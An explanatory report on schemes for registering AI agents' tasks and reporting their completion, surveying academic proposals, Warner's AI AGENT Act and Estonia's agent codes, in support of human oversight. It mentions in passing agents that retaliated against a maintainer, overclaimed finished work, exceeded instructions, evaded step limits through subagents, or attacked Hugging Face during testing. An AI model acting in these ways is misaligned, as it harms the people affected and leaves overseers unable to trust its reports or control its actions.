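# Registering AI agents' planned tasks and reporting their completion

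## What would be declared, and what would be reported

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, in software or in the physical world, with limited human direction. To register a task, the agent or whoever runs it would file a *task declaration* before the work starts, stating the goal, the limits, the responsible party and when the task counts as finished. After the task ends, the agent or whoever runs it would file a *close-out report*, stating the outcome, any departures from the declaration and anything still running. As of December 2026, no law or published proposal clearly requires both records for every task. Parts of such a scheme exist, including software protocols that track the state of a task, plans to register agents or models, and laws that require a report after certain kinds of harm.

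### Agents and the people behind them

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, because agents also deal directly with the outside world, such as a flight-booking website. It distinguishes them from conventional programs because they can work from a vague instruction. The 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had to make at least three calls to other programs on their own, without step-by-step instructions, and be able to change things on a computer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes drones, robots and any agent that another agent creates. An agent that another agent starts to do part of its task is called a *subagent*.

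Suppose that Anna asks a travel company's agent to book her a trip to Lisbon: flights and a hotel from 12 to 16 May, for at most €900, by Friday evening. Anna is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The travel company is the *operator*, because it runs the agent and sets it to work. The airline and the hotel, whose websites the agent visits, are *counterparties*. If Anna ran the agent on her own laptop, she would be principal and operator at once. (Some authors use "operator" differently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* it means a user who stays in charge throughout, at the lowest of five levels of autonomy; at the highest, the user only observes.)

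Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot's errors do harm mostly when a person acts on them. That person has a chance to check first, but an agent's errors can take effect directly. For example, in TechRadar's *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, the head of Estonia's e-Residency programme says that a clerk might send an invoice to the wrong customer, while an agent with access to the customer database could send it to thousands.

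Another difficulty is that an agent may keep working after its user has stopped watching, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits. In *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, says of "set-it-and-forget-it" systems that "whoever got it started might be long gone". Somebody could pay for ten years of computing in advance and walk away. In Anna's milder case, the agent might stop if it finds no trip under €900 by Friday, or it might keep searching for months with access to her card details. The airline wouldn't know which, and quite possibly neither would Anna.

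### Four things called registration

Governments and researchers use the word "registration" for entries about models, providers, agents and tasks, and these answer different questions.

A model register lists the AI models on which agents and other products run. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers to which developers would report a model's size, training data, computing power and test results before public release. Developers would then confirm or correct the entries twice a year. A provider register lists companies, and its basic use is legal. McKernon and colleagues explain that a corporation that registers must name somebody to receive court papers, which makes it possible to sue the corporation. Other industries also have registers of both companies and products. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has registers of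 food facilities, drugs and medical devices.

An agent register links each agent to a person. Estonia has drafted a bill to create one, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. Under the bill, people could obtain a code for their agent, and a central database would show on whose behalf it acts. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's e-government systems, objects that registration achieves nothing unless the agent also has a strong means of authentication. The same objection applies to registering tasks, since a rogue agent could give someone else's task number as easily as someone else's agent code.

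A task register is a store of task declarations and close-out reports that authorised parties can query. One agent might have thousands of entries. The nearest equivalent in current software is the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard for communication between agents, which *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes. Under this protocol, an "Agent Card" identifies an agent and the kinds of work it accepts, while each "Task" has its own status, which moves from submitted to working to completed or failed. But each participating agent tracks the task independently, so the protocol alone doesn't give outsiders a common record to consult.

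Now suppose that the airline notices Anna's agent holding forty seats on one flight. The four registers would help it to very different degrees.

| Register of | What the airline would learn | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Who developed the underlying model, and how it performed in tests | Who is using the model today, and for what |
| Providers | Which company supplies the booking agent, and where to send a legal claim | Which customer's job led to the forty seats |
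| Agents | That this agent is acting for Anna | What Anna asked for, and whether that job is already over |
| Tasks | That the job is one return trip to Lisbon and ends on Friday | Whether the declaration is truthful, and what else the agent is doing |

Only the task entry shows the airline that forty seats cannot be right. But the entry also states that Anna will pay up to €900, which she would rather keep from the airline. A usable register would therefore have to show different parts of an entry to different readers. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that linking an agent to a person does not require publishing the person's name, and that access could be restricted to authorised parties, for example for legal action.

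### The cycle, from declaration to end of authority

The declaration comes first, and it states the goal, the responsible party, a *scope* and an *endpoint*. The scope is the systems, data, actions, spending and time that the agent may use. The endpoint is the condition or date at which the task counts as over and the agent's authority ends. Anna's endpoint is a confirmed booking or Friday evening, whichever comes sooner.

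A declaration cannot sensibly list every step. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a language model decides at each point what the agent does next, and two runs of the same agent on the same task may take different paths. A list of steps could be wrong within a minute, whereas a spending limit applies on any path. Registration also needs a rule for what counts as a task. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), a framework for running agents inside organisations, separates exchanging information from explicitly delegating work, and its task records include only accepted delegations. Under that rule, Anna could ask the agent about the weather in Lisbon without a declaration, but she would need one to tell it to book.

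While the agent works, somebody or something has to compare its actions with the declared scope. This requires an *action log*, a record written by the surrounding software rather than by the agent. A €300 hotel charge would be within the scope, but an attempt to open Anna's work email would be outside it.

Plans also change for good reasons. If the cheapest trip costs €950, Anna may well agree to pay it. The register then needs an *amendment*, a recorded change to the declaration while the work is under way. Without one, a later reader could not tell an approved change from a breach. Anna or someone else with the authority must approve the change, because a spending limit does not constrain an agent that can raise it without approval.

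The close-out report is due when the task ends. For Anna, it would list the bookings, the extra €50 and perhaps a hotel reservation that she will be charged for unless she cancels it by 1 May. A bare status of "completed" would be a poor substitute, because a task can show that status even when something went wrong. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes a job that its task board showed as done, although the agent's run had ended in an error and the agent had never written the required report. The agent that had ordered the work had to rely on the files left behind. It fixed two defects and posted a second task to check the result. This is a single case from the paper's own system, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

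A report also does not prove that the work was done. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends accepting an agent's work on the basis of task-specific evidence, such as automatic checks or expert review, and not only the agent's message that it has finished. An *overclaim* is a report of work that the action log shows the agent did not do. For example, if Anna's report lists a hotel booking that is not in the log, she may not find out until she arrives at the hotel.

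Finally, the agent's authority ends. It loses its access to Anna's card and accounts, and any subagents lose theirs. The TechRadar article suggests that permissions could last for a single transaction, a working day or the length of a contract, and then expire automatically. Automatic expiry matters because, if access ended only when a close-out report arrived, an agent that crashed without reporting, like the one on the task board, would keep its access indefinitely.

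### What the records are meant to achieve

One purpose is to trace responsibility. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* recounts how an agent banned from an open-source software project published an angry post about the maintainer who had blocked it. Six days later, somebody claiming to be the operator came forward and denied having directed the attack. An agent register could have identified the operator sooner, and a task declaration would have recorded the operator's stated goal for the agent, which could then be compared with the denial. This assumes that the operator would have registered, and people who run agents anonymously are the least likely to do so. Most of the products in the index by Staufer and colleagues do not even disclose to third parties, by default, that they are AI.

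Delegation makes tracing even harder. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center imagines an agent that splits one task among thousands of subagents, so no human can easily reconstruct who decided what. A register would help only if each subagent's entry linked to the original declaration and stayed within its scope.

The records should also show when an agent departs from its declared task. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on research priorities, lists ten hazards of agents, including behaviour that drifts outside authorised limits undetected. The safeguards it lists include continuously checking an agent against a baseline of its behaviour. A declaration allows a narrower check, against the task itself. Booking a flight to Madrid is normal for a travel agent's software,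 so a baseline check would not flag it, but it clearly departs from Anna's task.

A third use is finding abandoned agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey of organisations that use agents, found that 59% clearly document an agent's purpose, but only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents and 19% are highly confident that they retire them fully. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for managing such software and has an interest in alarming numbers, but that does not obviously explain the gap between documenting agents and retiring them. Something like the cycle's opening record is fairly common, though for whole agents rather than single tasks, and the closing steps are rare.

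Technical signals can reveal some of these agents. The *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) requires an agent to register with a monitoring server before it reports anything else, to declare how often it will send a sign of life (at least every 300 seconds), and to deregister when it stops operating there. The agent can also state how long it must go without progress to count as stalled. These signals would reveal an agent that has crashed or become stuck, but not one that is still comparing fares to Lisbon in June although its task was due to end in the spring. Finding that agent requires knowing when the task was due to end, which a declared endpoint would show.

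Finally, operators and regulators could learn from a large set of close-out reports which kinds of task agents finish, how often they need amendments and what they tend to leave behind. Little is publicly known about agents at present, and only four of the 30 agents in the index have published agent-specific safety evaluations. Whether close-out reports would add to that knowledge depends on how truthful they are, and an agent's own account is weak evidence unless it can be checked against the log.

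### Close-out reports and incident reports

An incident report is due only when something has gone wrong, and usually only if the law specifies that kind of failure. In the US, for example, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and all 50 states require notice of certain leaks of personal data, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explained in September 2026. But developers have no general federal duty to disclose that their AI deceived somebody or evaded a restriction if no concrete harm followed.

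A close-out report is due for every declared task, including those that went well. If a task passes its endpoint and no report arrives, the register shows the gap and somebody can investigate. With incident reports alone, an outsider cannot tell whether a company that files none had no incidents, failed to notice them, or chose not to report them. Routine reports also show how many tasks were carried out, which incident reports do not. That number is needed to interpret an incident count, since fifty incidents among a thousand tasks is a far higher rate than fifty among ten million.

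The close-out report and the incident report cannot replace each other. If Anna's agent books the wrong hotel and the hotel refunds her, the close-out report should mention the mistake, though probably no incident law would apply. If the agent leaks her card number on Tuesday, the bank needs to know that day, so a close-out report due on Friday would come too late.

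## Proposals from scholars and policy groups

Since 2024, lawyers, computer scientists and policy groups have published at least eight proposals for identifying AI agents or limiting how long they run. Most would register the agent rather than the task. Several include something close to a task declaration, but none clearly requires a report when each task ends.

### Inventories, licence plates and step limits

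In his 2024 interview, Zittrain complains that nobody keeps an inventory of where AI models are at work, who set them up, how they work and "what the initial expectations were". He wants the expectations recorded so that people can notice when a system ends up doing something else, as when somebody opens a paint can with a screwdriver. This record of expectations is the closest his proposal comes to a task declaration. But he does not design a register. He does not say who would keep the inventory or when entries would be due, and he does not call for an entry when a job ends.

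Zittrain proposes that data an agent sends over the internet carry a label identifying it as an agent's and providing a way to reach the person or program behind it. Like a car's licence plate, the label need not show the owner's name to everyone. He would encourage people to use labels by capping their legal liability if something goes wrong. Others could then be suspicious of unlabelled agents, as a pizzeria might be if one ordered a thousand pizzas. The cap would mainly motivate companies with money to lose.

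Zittrain's third suggestion is that an agent should stop after a certain number of steps until a human restarts it. He borrows the idea from the "time to live" carried by each packet of data on the internet, which is the number of times routers can still pass it on. Each router that forwards the packet lowers the number by one, and the router that lowers it to zero discards the packet. Without this limit, a packet in a badly configured network could circle forever. Some kinds of agent might get more steps than others, and the allowance would be visible, so a website could be wary of an agent that arrives with a million steps.

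A step limit takes effect even if the user has forgotten about the agent, but it doesn't set a date by which the agent must stop. Suppose that Anna's travel agent has 2,000 steps. It could use them all comparing hotels by Tuesday, three days before her deadline, or it could check one fare a day and run for more than five years. An end date would prevent the second case, so a register would probably need both limits. Restarts are another weak point, since a person asked to let the agent continue may simply click yes. Zittrain similarly says of permission prompts that people who want to see an app's dancing hamster will agree to whatever it asks for.

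Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes that an agent's developer or deployer submit three things to a regulator before the agent goes into use: the actions it may take on its own (its "action space"), the number it may take in a row before a human intervenes, and evidence that shorter runs have been safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. The agent would count its own actions and shut down at the limit, whether or not it had finished its task.

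Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, calls a sequence of an agent's actions "acceptable" if it carries a low risk of human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe, and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. If there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, sequences of *T* actions count as acceptable and the regulator may permit them. Enough good experience with *T* actions would justify permitting *T* + 1, and so on. He counts actions because they are easy to observe, whereas nobody can observe the whole state of the world or list in advance every state that leads to catastrophe. The count could include only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, and leave out internal reasoning. He intends these limits to slow the growth of agents' autonomy.

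The step from *T* − 1 to *T* is plausible if one more action rarely matters much, but three instructions to a bank can do more damage than ten thousand web searches. Osogami concedes that length does not directly measure risk, and he relies on the action space to exclude inherently dangerous actions. The larger problem for task registration is that the filing he proposes describes a type of agent and would not change from one job to the next.

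An agent could also get around its own limit by starting another agent. Osogami would therefore count the actions of cooperating agents together and cap the total. A central controller could keep the count, or the agents could report their actions to one another. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

### Agent cards and agent profiles

Of the early proposals, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to describing what a task declaration would contain. An agent's messages and requests would carry an identifier, which could be linked to an "agent card". The card might list the agent's goal, its tools and permissions, whether a user or another agent started it, and whether it has a set lifetime. The goal entry includes both what the user specified and what the system appears to be achieving. If Anna's card showed "book one trip to Lisbon"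 next to "hold as many seats as possible", the airline would see the problem at once. However, somebody would have to work out the apparent goal and keep it up to date.

The card would record only whether the agent has an endpoint, in the form of a set lifetime. Instead of a close-out report, the companies that run agents and the services that agents use would keep activity logs for investigators to consult after an incident. Chan and colleagues add that some logs must outlast the agent, because harm can appear late and because a user can start a second agent with the same instructions and memory as the first. Restarts would be a problem for a task register too. If a task ends on Friday and the same user starts an identical one on Saturday, the register should link the two entries, because otherwise anyone could evade a time limit by splitting a long job into short ones.

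Websites and other services could enforce the scheme by refusing agents without identifiers. The paper acknowledges that an agent might still get in by using a website as a human would, and that when people run downloaded models on their own hardware, there is no intermediary company to attach a card. It also warns that records of what agents do may amount to records of what their users do, so the data collected should depend on the risk. It does not recommend immediate adoption. With the card alone, a reader has to trust whoever filled it in. In their 2025 paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues add certification, in which someone verifies claims about a particular agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has, and can later revoke the certification.

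A more detailed design came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry. As Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe it, an agent would sign up with a third-party registry, which would tie it to a legally responsible person or company and issue a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In identity software, "pairwise" usually means that each party the agent deals with sees a different identifier. An airline and a hotel dealing with the same agent could not match identifiers to pool what they know about its user, but either could ask the registry to trace the agent if it did harm.

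The registry would also hold an "agent profile", filed in advance. A standard profile would list the models behind the agent, the tests they have undergone, the agent's principal, what the agent may do, and who approved that. Other fields would depend on the setting, such as "intent", a high-level description of what the agent is trying to achieve. Counterparties would choose how much to check. A shop might ignore the identifier, while a bank could ask for proof of authorisation before moving a large sum. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it only through legal process. According to the paper, industry could start on this with existing and proposed standards, without a new law or public body.

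Whether a profile works as a task declaration depends on how long the agent exists. The proposed identifiers are meant to suit agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. If a travel company starts a new agent for each customer and deletes it afterwards, the profile and the task declaration are almost the same document. If one agent serves thousands of customers, its intent field will probably contain something like "books travel", which makes the profile only an entry in an agent register. The pseudonyms also have a drawback, because an agent could hold one seat with each of forty airlines without any airline seeing the pattern. The registry could see it only if the airlines sent it queries or reports.

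The workshop also discussed reporting after the fact, but on models rather than individual agents. AI companies would publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, with figures such as rates of misuse, task success, cheating and attempted escapes. Hadfield and colleagues say that developers already have most of this data. The cards could provide some of the same information as a large set of close-out reports, such as how often agents finish their work. They could not show whether Anna's task failed or whether her agent is still running.

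### Registers with legal consequences

Other proposals would give registration legal force. In *AI Agents* (2025), the Center for AI Policy urged the US Congress to create an "Autonomy Passport". Before releasing an agent that can handle money, control devices or run code, a company would register it in a federal system. The registration would state what the agent can do, where it can operate, how the company tested it and whom to contact in an emergency. Technical guardrails would limit the most capable agents to pre-approved actions, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could suspend them. A qualified person, such as a physician or a grid engineer, would have to approve actions that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure.

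The recommendation for an agent passport does not include task entries, end dates or closing reports. The passport would help an authority find an agent and stop it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a similar document, an "autonomy certificate" that an outside body would issue to developers. It would describe how an agent behaves, to help other developers and agents decide whether to deal with it.

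Registration also has to be enforced. For registers of AI models, Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes penalising commercial buyers as well as sellers. A business would have to check that a model is registered, possibly each time it uses the model, just as employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. Suspending the registration would then work as an off-switch, because customers would have to stop using the model. The same rule could be applied to tasks. If airlines accepted bookings only from agents with an open task entry, closing the entry on Friday would stop Anna's agent from booking, even if she and the travel company had forgotten about it.

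Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss tying registration to liability. Any agent that makes a contract or transaction could have to be registered to a person or organisation responsible for everything it does, or agents could be made legal persons with assets that a court could seize. Hadfield and Koh do not choose between these options. They also ask how long records of an agent's conduct should last. Future trading partners can use the records to avoid an agent that broke a contract, but in some economic models, erasing records leaves people better off, for instance because customers no longer concentrate on the few agents with long, favourable histories. Anyone running a task register would likewise have to decide how long to keep close-out reports.

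Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, would attract registrations with legal protection, much as company law attracts people to incorporate. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records defined attributes and brings limited liability, which courts could set aside. Full registration requires a surety bond, meaning a guarantee that money will be available for claims, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read. Werbach expects the registry to make an insurance market possible, so that the system could sustain itself without government mandates. The bond is a useful addition, because none of the other proposals sets money aside in advance. But an insurer would surely want to know about tasks too, since an agent that books flights is a different risk from the same agent trading shares. (A looser voluntary scheme comes from Dyson,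 in *A critical and timely question*, who supports listing public-facing agents in a planned ".agent" registry and discloses that she is an adviser to the project.)

A November 2026 paper by Blycha and colleagues goes furthest in connecting a register to an agent's actions. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an independent registry would hold each agent as a "legal object" tied to an identified person or company. "Smart legal instruments" would be attached to this object, such as contracts that software can evaluate under current law while the agent works. Revoking the agent's authority would act as a legal kill switch. For defence, the paper treats a mission plan, which is effectively a task declaration, as a smart legal instrument. An instrument could in principle hold Anna's trip too. AULA is still largely untried, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.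 It also lists participants who stay outside the framework among its limits.

| Proposal | Who declares what, and to whom | When | Endpoint | Report when a task ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zittrain | Agents' messages carry a label for counterparties; an inventory, with no named keeper, records initial expectations | Label with each message; inventory unspecified | Step limit, until a human restarts the agent | No |
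| Chan and colleagues (2024) | The company running the agent gives its goal, tools and permissions to selected counterparties and authorities | When the agent interacts with others | Only if the card lists a set lifetime | No; activity logs instead |
| Osogami | Developer or deployer gives a regulator the permitted actions, step limit and safety evidence | Before deployment | Step limit | No |
| Center for AI Policy | Company gives a federal system the agent's abilities, places of use, tests and emergency contact | Before release | None, but CISA can suspend the agent | No |
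| Hadfield and Koh | An accountable person or organisation registers the agent; the keeper is left open | Before the agent makes contracts | None | No; possible records of past conduct |
| Werbach | Whoever registers the agent gives a blockchain registry its identity and, at higher tiers, its attributes and a bond | At registration | None | No |
| Hadfield and colleagues | The agent gives a third-party registry its principal, its authorisation and sometimes its intent | Before counterparties query it | None required | No; quarterly figures on models |
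| Blycha and colleagues | A responsible person or company registers the agent and its legal instruments with an independent registry | Before the agent acts, with checks as it works | Revocation of authority | No |

Most of these proposals are meant to help find a responsible person after an agent has done harm, which helps explain the lack of close-out reports. A name and a log may be enough for that purpose. A close-out report matters more when nothing has visibly gone wrong, as with an agent that is still searching for fares in June.

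### A standard for judging what an agent did

The main argument for declaring a task in advance is that it sets a standard before anyone knows the outcome. A log can show that an agent spent €300, but not whether it was supposed to. *Governing AI Agents (2025)* notes that software agents, unlike human ones, can automatically keep detailed records of their actions, but that they work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. With a declaration, software can do part of the checking. It can compare ten thousand payments with a declared €900 limit, whereas without one a person would have to judge whether each payment was sensible.

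The standard could also matter in court. Hadfield and Koh explain that a principal is ordinarily liable only for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the principal allowed, and a dated declaration would be good evidence of it. Apparent authority depends on what the other side could reasonably believe the principal had allowed. An airline that could read the declared limit before accepting a booking could hardly argue that forty seats looked authorised, but it could argue this if the limit were hidden to protect Anna's privacy. A registry might avoid this problem by confirming whether a booking is within scope without revealing her budget.

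A harder problem is that operators have a stake in how their declarations are worded. If a narrow scope limits liability, an operator could declare very little, let the agent do much more, and call any harm unauthorised. If departures from the declaration bring penalties, the operator could declare almost everything. Linking the agent's access to its declaration would help with under-declaring, because an agent with a declared budget of €900 would get a payment card with €900 on it. Operators would still have a reason to over-declare unless broader declarations carried some disadvantage, such as a larger bond.

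There is also legal disagreement about how far a narrow declaration would protect an operator. Hadfield and Koh warn that few legal regimes hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or control. Blycha and colleagues reply that liability depends on whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions, so in their view a company cannot escape liability by saying its agent was unpredictable. If they are right, an operator must guard against its agent exceeding the declared scope. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may test part of this, since it concerns whether an AI company's safeguards were adequate.

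An agent that stays within its declared scope may still cause harm. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that the significance of a step depends on the steps before it. A hotel's agent might be allowed to read the guest list and to email suppliers, yet emailing a supplier straight after reading the list could be a leak. Osogami has the same worry on a much larger scale, about long sequences of individually harmless actions. A scope written as a list of permitted actions would miss both problems. A match with the declaration is therefore only weak reassurance, though a departure from it is still a good reason to investigate.

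The argument favours registering tasks over registering agents in one respect. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and that today a "single" agent is often several running copies based on more than one model. After an accident, it may be hard to establish which AI was responsible. Anna's instruction remains one instruction however many copies work on it. If forty copies each book one seat, each copy may seem to have acted properly, but together they have exceeded her task.

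### Instructions such as "make $1 million"

All this assumes that the declaration is specific enough to rule something out. Hadfield and Koh expect instructions to become increasingly general, such as "go make $1 million". Declaring that task would rule out almost nothing, since selling phone cases, trading shares and playing online poker would all fit. Zittrain writes that spelling out every limit may take the user more effort than telling the agent how to do the job, which would defeat the purpose of delegating it.

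The example is more specific in its original form, however. Hadfield and Koh take it from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, whose full version gives the agent $100,000 to invest and a few months to make the money on a retail web platform. That rules out the shares and the poker, and an agent that borrowed another $200,000 would arguably have exceeded its scope. "A few months" would have to become a date. The instruction still leaves open whether the agent may hire people, sign a lease or start forty subagents, but the user could answer such questions on a form without knowing how the agent will proceed.

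*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary (2026)*, which advises software teams on when to use an agent, recommends agents for work whose steps nobody can define in advance, but still calls for a measurable target, such as cutting discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 episodes. It advises against agents where nobody can verify the outcome, or where actions are irreversible or high-stakes. A measurable target shows when a task is complete, but does not limit what the agent may do to complete it. An agent told to make a million dollars could reach that total through fraud. Zittrain recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that destroys the world to make more paperclips, even though its output is easy to measure.

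An operator could instead register the general goal at the start and the particular jobs as they emerge. A job such as "Order 2,000 phone cases for at most $8,000 by 1 March" is as definite as Anna's trip. *The Agent Operating System (AOS) (2026)* describes a suitable format, in which each version of a plan links back to the original intent and a separate record shows what the agent did. Registering jobs in this way is probably the best reply to the objection, but the agent would write most of the declarations itself, and if nobody reviewed them, it would be setting the standard for its own conduct. Requiring a person to approve only the jobs above a certain cost would reduce the work of reviewing, though smaller jobs would then go unreviewed.

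Counterparties can learn something even from a vague declaration, as they can from Zittrain's label with a million steps. Under the graduated checks that Hadfield and colleagues describe, a bank might refuse to open an account for an agent authorised to do "anything lawful", while a bookshop would still sell it a book. This works only while broad authorisations are unusual. If most customers don't bother to write anything narrower for their agents, the bank can refuse those agents only by turning away most of its customers.

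A declaration also does not have to mention everything. Hadfield and Koh compare instructions to an AI with contracts, which never cover every eventuality; people fill the gaps with shared norms. An instruction to "make $1 million" does not permit fraud just because it doesn't forbid it. AULA would have software consult the relevant law as the agent acts, so the declaration would need to state only the limits that the law does not set, such as the budget and the end date. It is unclear whether software can reliably apply a fraud statute to a new sales scheme.

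The objection therefore succeeds against a register that records only goals, but it is much weaker against one that also requires a spending limit, a list of accounts and an end date. For a very general job those limits will be wide, so the register will catch only large departures, such as the borrowed $200,000 or a shop still trading a year after it was supposed to close.

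## Bills, rules and government schemes

Governments have started to write rules for AI agents, but none of the main texts provides for registering tasks. A bill in the US Senate would register the companies that supply agents. Estonia's cabinet has approved a bill that would let people register a code for an agent that acts for them. The EU will require companies to register some AI systems, whether or not those systems are agents. China has issued guidelines for agents, and the Australian government has told its agencies how to shut individual agents down.

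### A US register of companies that supply agents

The most detailed of these texts is a U.S. Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released it as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July. The U.S. Senate record shows that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which analysed the introduced version, describes it as pending there and likely to change. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced.

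The bill is mainly about competition. Online platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to let people use other companies' agents, on the same terms that apply to the people themselves. A large shopping site, for example, could not reserve its checkout for its own assistant. To keep out untrustworthy agents, the draft would admit only those registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

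In a short summary titled *AI AGENT Act*, Senator Mark Warner's office promises a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". Under the draft itself, however, it is providers who register, meaning whoever operates or offers agents. A travel company would register once, regardless of how many agents it ran or how many customers used them. The definition also includes people who run an agent only for themselves. If Anna lived in the US and ran her booking agent on her own laptop, she would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a large travel site's interface. In *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), DLA Piper, another law firm, expects the registry to also track which agents users have designated, which would link agents to their principals but still not to tasks.

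The draft's timetable suits registering companies better than registering individual tasks, which may be due within days. The FTC could let providers register by attesting that they meet its terms. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration, and it is unclear from the draft whether agents could work in the meantime.

Warner's bill would rely partly on platforms for enforcement, allowing but not requiring them to refuse agents whose providers had not registered. Hadfield's penalties for buyers of unregistered AI models would be stricter. Under Warner's bill, the FTC could also deregister providers that break the rules, and it would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a person's browser and use a website as that person would.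 Such an agent could avoid the register if the website did not detect it.

When Warner introduced the bill, he cited an attack that month on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The bill's registration duty would not have covered those agents, because no consumer had authorised them to act on a platform, as the draft's definition requires.

### Authority without an end date

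The closest thing to a task declaration in the U.S. Senate draft is in its definition of a "custodial user agent", an agent that acts for a consumer. Such an agent must have its user's express authority to deal with a platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Somebody therefore has to record the authority, and it must have some limit. But the draft does not list what the record must contain, and nobody has to file it with the FTC. Authority to "book a trip to Lisbon for at most €900 by Friday" would probably be enough, and authority to "manage my travel" might be too.

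The authority does not need an end date either. It ends when the user revokes it, and the draft covers revocation fairly thoroughly, requiring that it be easy for the user and reach the platform promptly. But a user who has forgotten she has an agent will not think to revoke its authority. If Anna's agent were still comparing fares in June, nothing in the draft would clearly require it to stop.

Later rules could set when an agent's access ends, which the bill does not. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, would have to find or write standards for "delegation credentials", digital proofs of what a user has authorised an agent to do. The FTC could also set the permitted scope of access for particular kinds of business. If the standards gave every credential an expiry date and the FTC made platforms check it, agents would lose access when their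 credentials expired, without any change to the bill. The law professor Ellen Goodman writes in Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* that the bill's prerequisites, including protection for privacy and security when agents deal with platforms, are not yet in place.

While the agent works, it must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. These records resemble an action log, but the draft makes the agent itself responsible for keeping them and doesn't require separate software to write them. NIST would also look for standards that make the records auditable. The user may have records deleted, which is a bigger problem for tracing responsibility. Anna might have good privacy reasons for doing this, but if her agent had held forty seats, she could also erase the evidence before the airline complained. Even if she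 kept the records, the draft gives the airline no right to see them.

The rule on delegation is stronger. An agent could not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user had specifically allowed it, and the second agent would have the same duties as the first. The rule may not cover subagents run by the same provider, because it refers to systems "operated by another entity", so Anna's travel company might be able to start forty subagents of its own without asking her.

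The draft does not require anyone to report that a task has ended. Its main reporting duties fall on platforms. A platform that denies an agent access on privacy or security grounds must send the FTC its reasons, which become public once personal and commercially sensitive details are removed. The provider then has a period, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem. Regulators would learn much more about the agents that platforms turned away than about what the admitted agents did. A companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, modelled on aviation's, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. That system would not produce routine reports on tasks that went well.

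The lack of a task declaration matters most when user and provider disagree about what the user wanted. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The draft bill forbids an agent to act against its user's directions or reasonable expectations, and a provider cannot escape this duty through its terms of service. But the bill does not settle whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. A declared price limit would at least show whether the agent had overspent, without an argument over what price the user could reasonably have expected.

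### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's plan also began as a way to limit what agents can do. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved ID codes for AI, as Euronews' *Estonia creates AI 'ID codes' to govern autonomous agents* (2026) and other reports called them. People often had to give an AI assistant complete access to their accounts, files and financial systems. The codes were supposed to give assistants limited, controllable powers instead, according to The News International's *How Estonia plans to control AI agents through digital identities* (2026).

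The government first planned to let both people and companies register agents, and to let one person register several. By late October, ERR News reported, it had narrowed the plan so that only private individuals could register, with one agent each. The minister of economic affairs, Liina Vahtras, described the code as an additional one that people register "for themselves", so that information systems can distinguish a person from the machine acting for that person. On this description, each person who registers would have their ordinary identification code and a second one for when a machine acts for them, so the register would identify the person as much as the agent.

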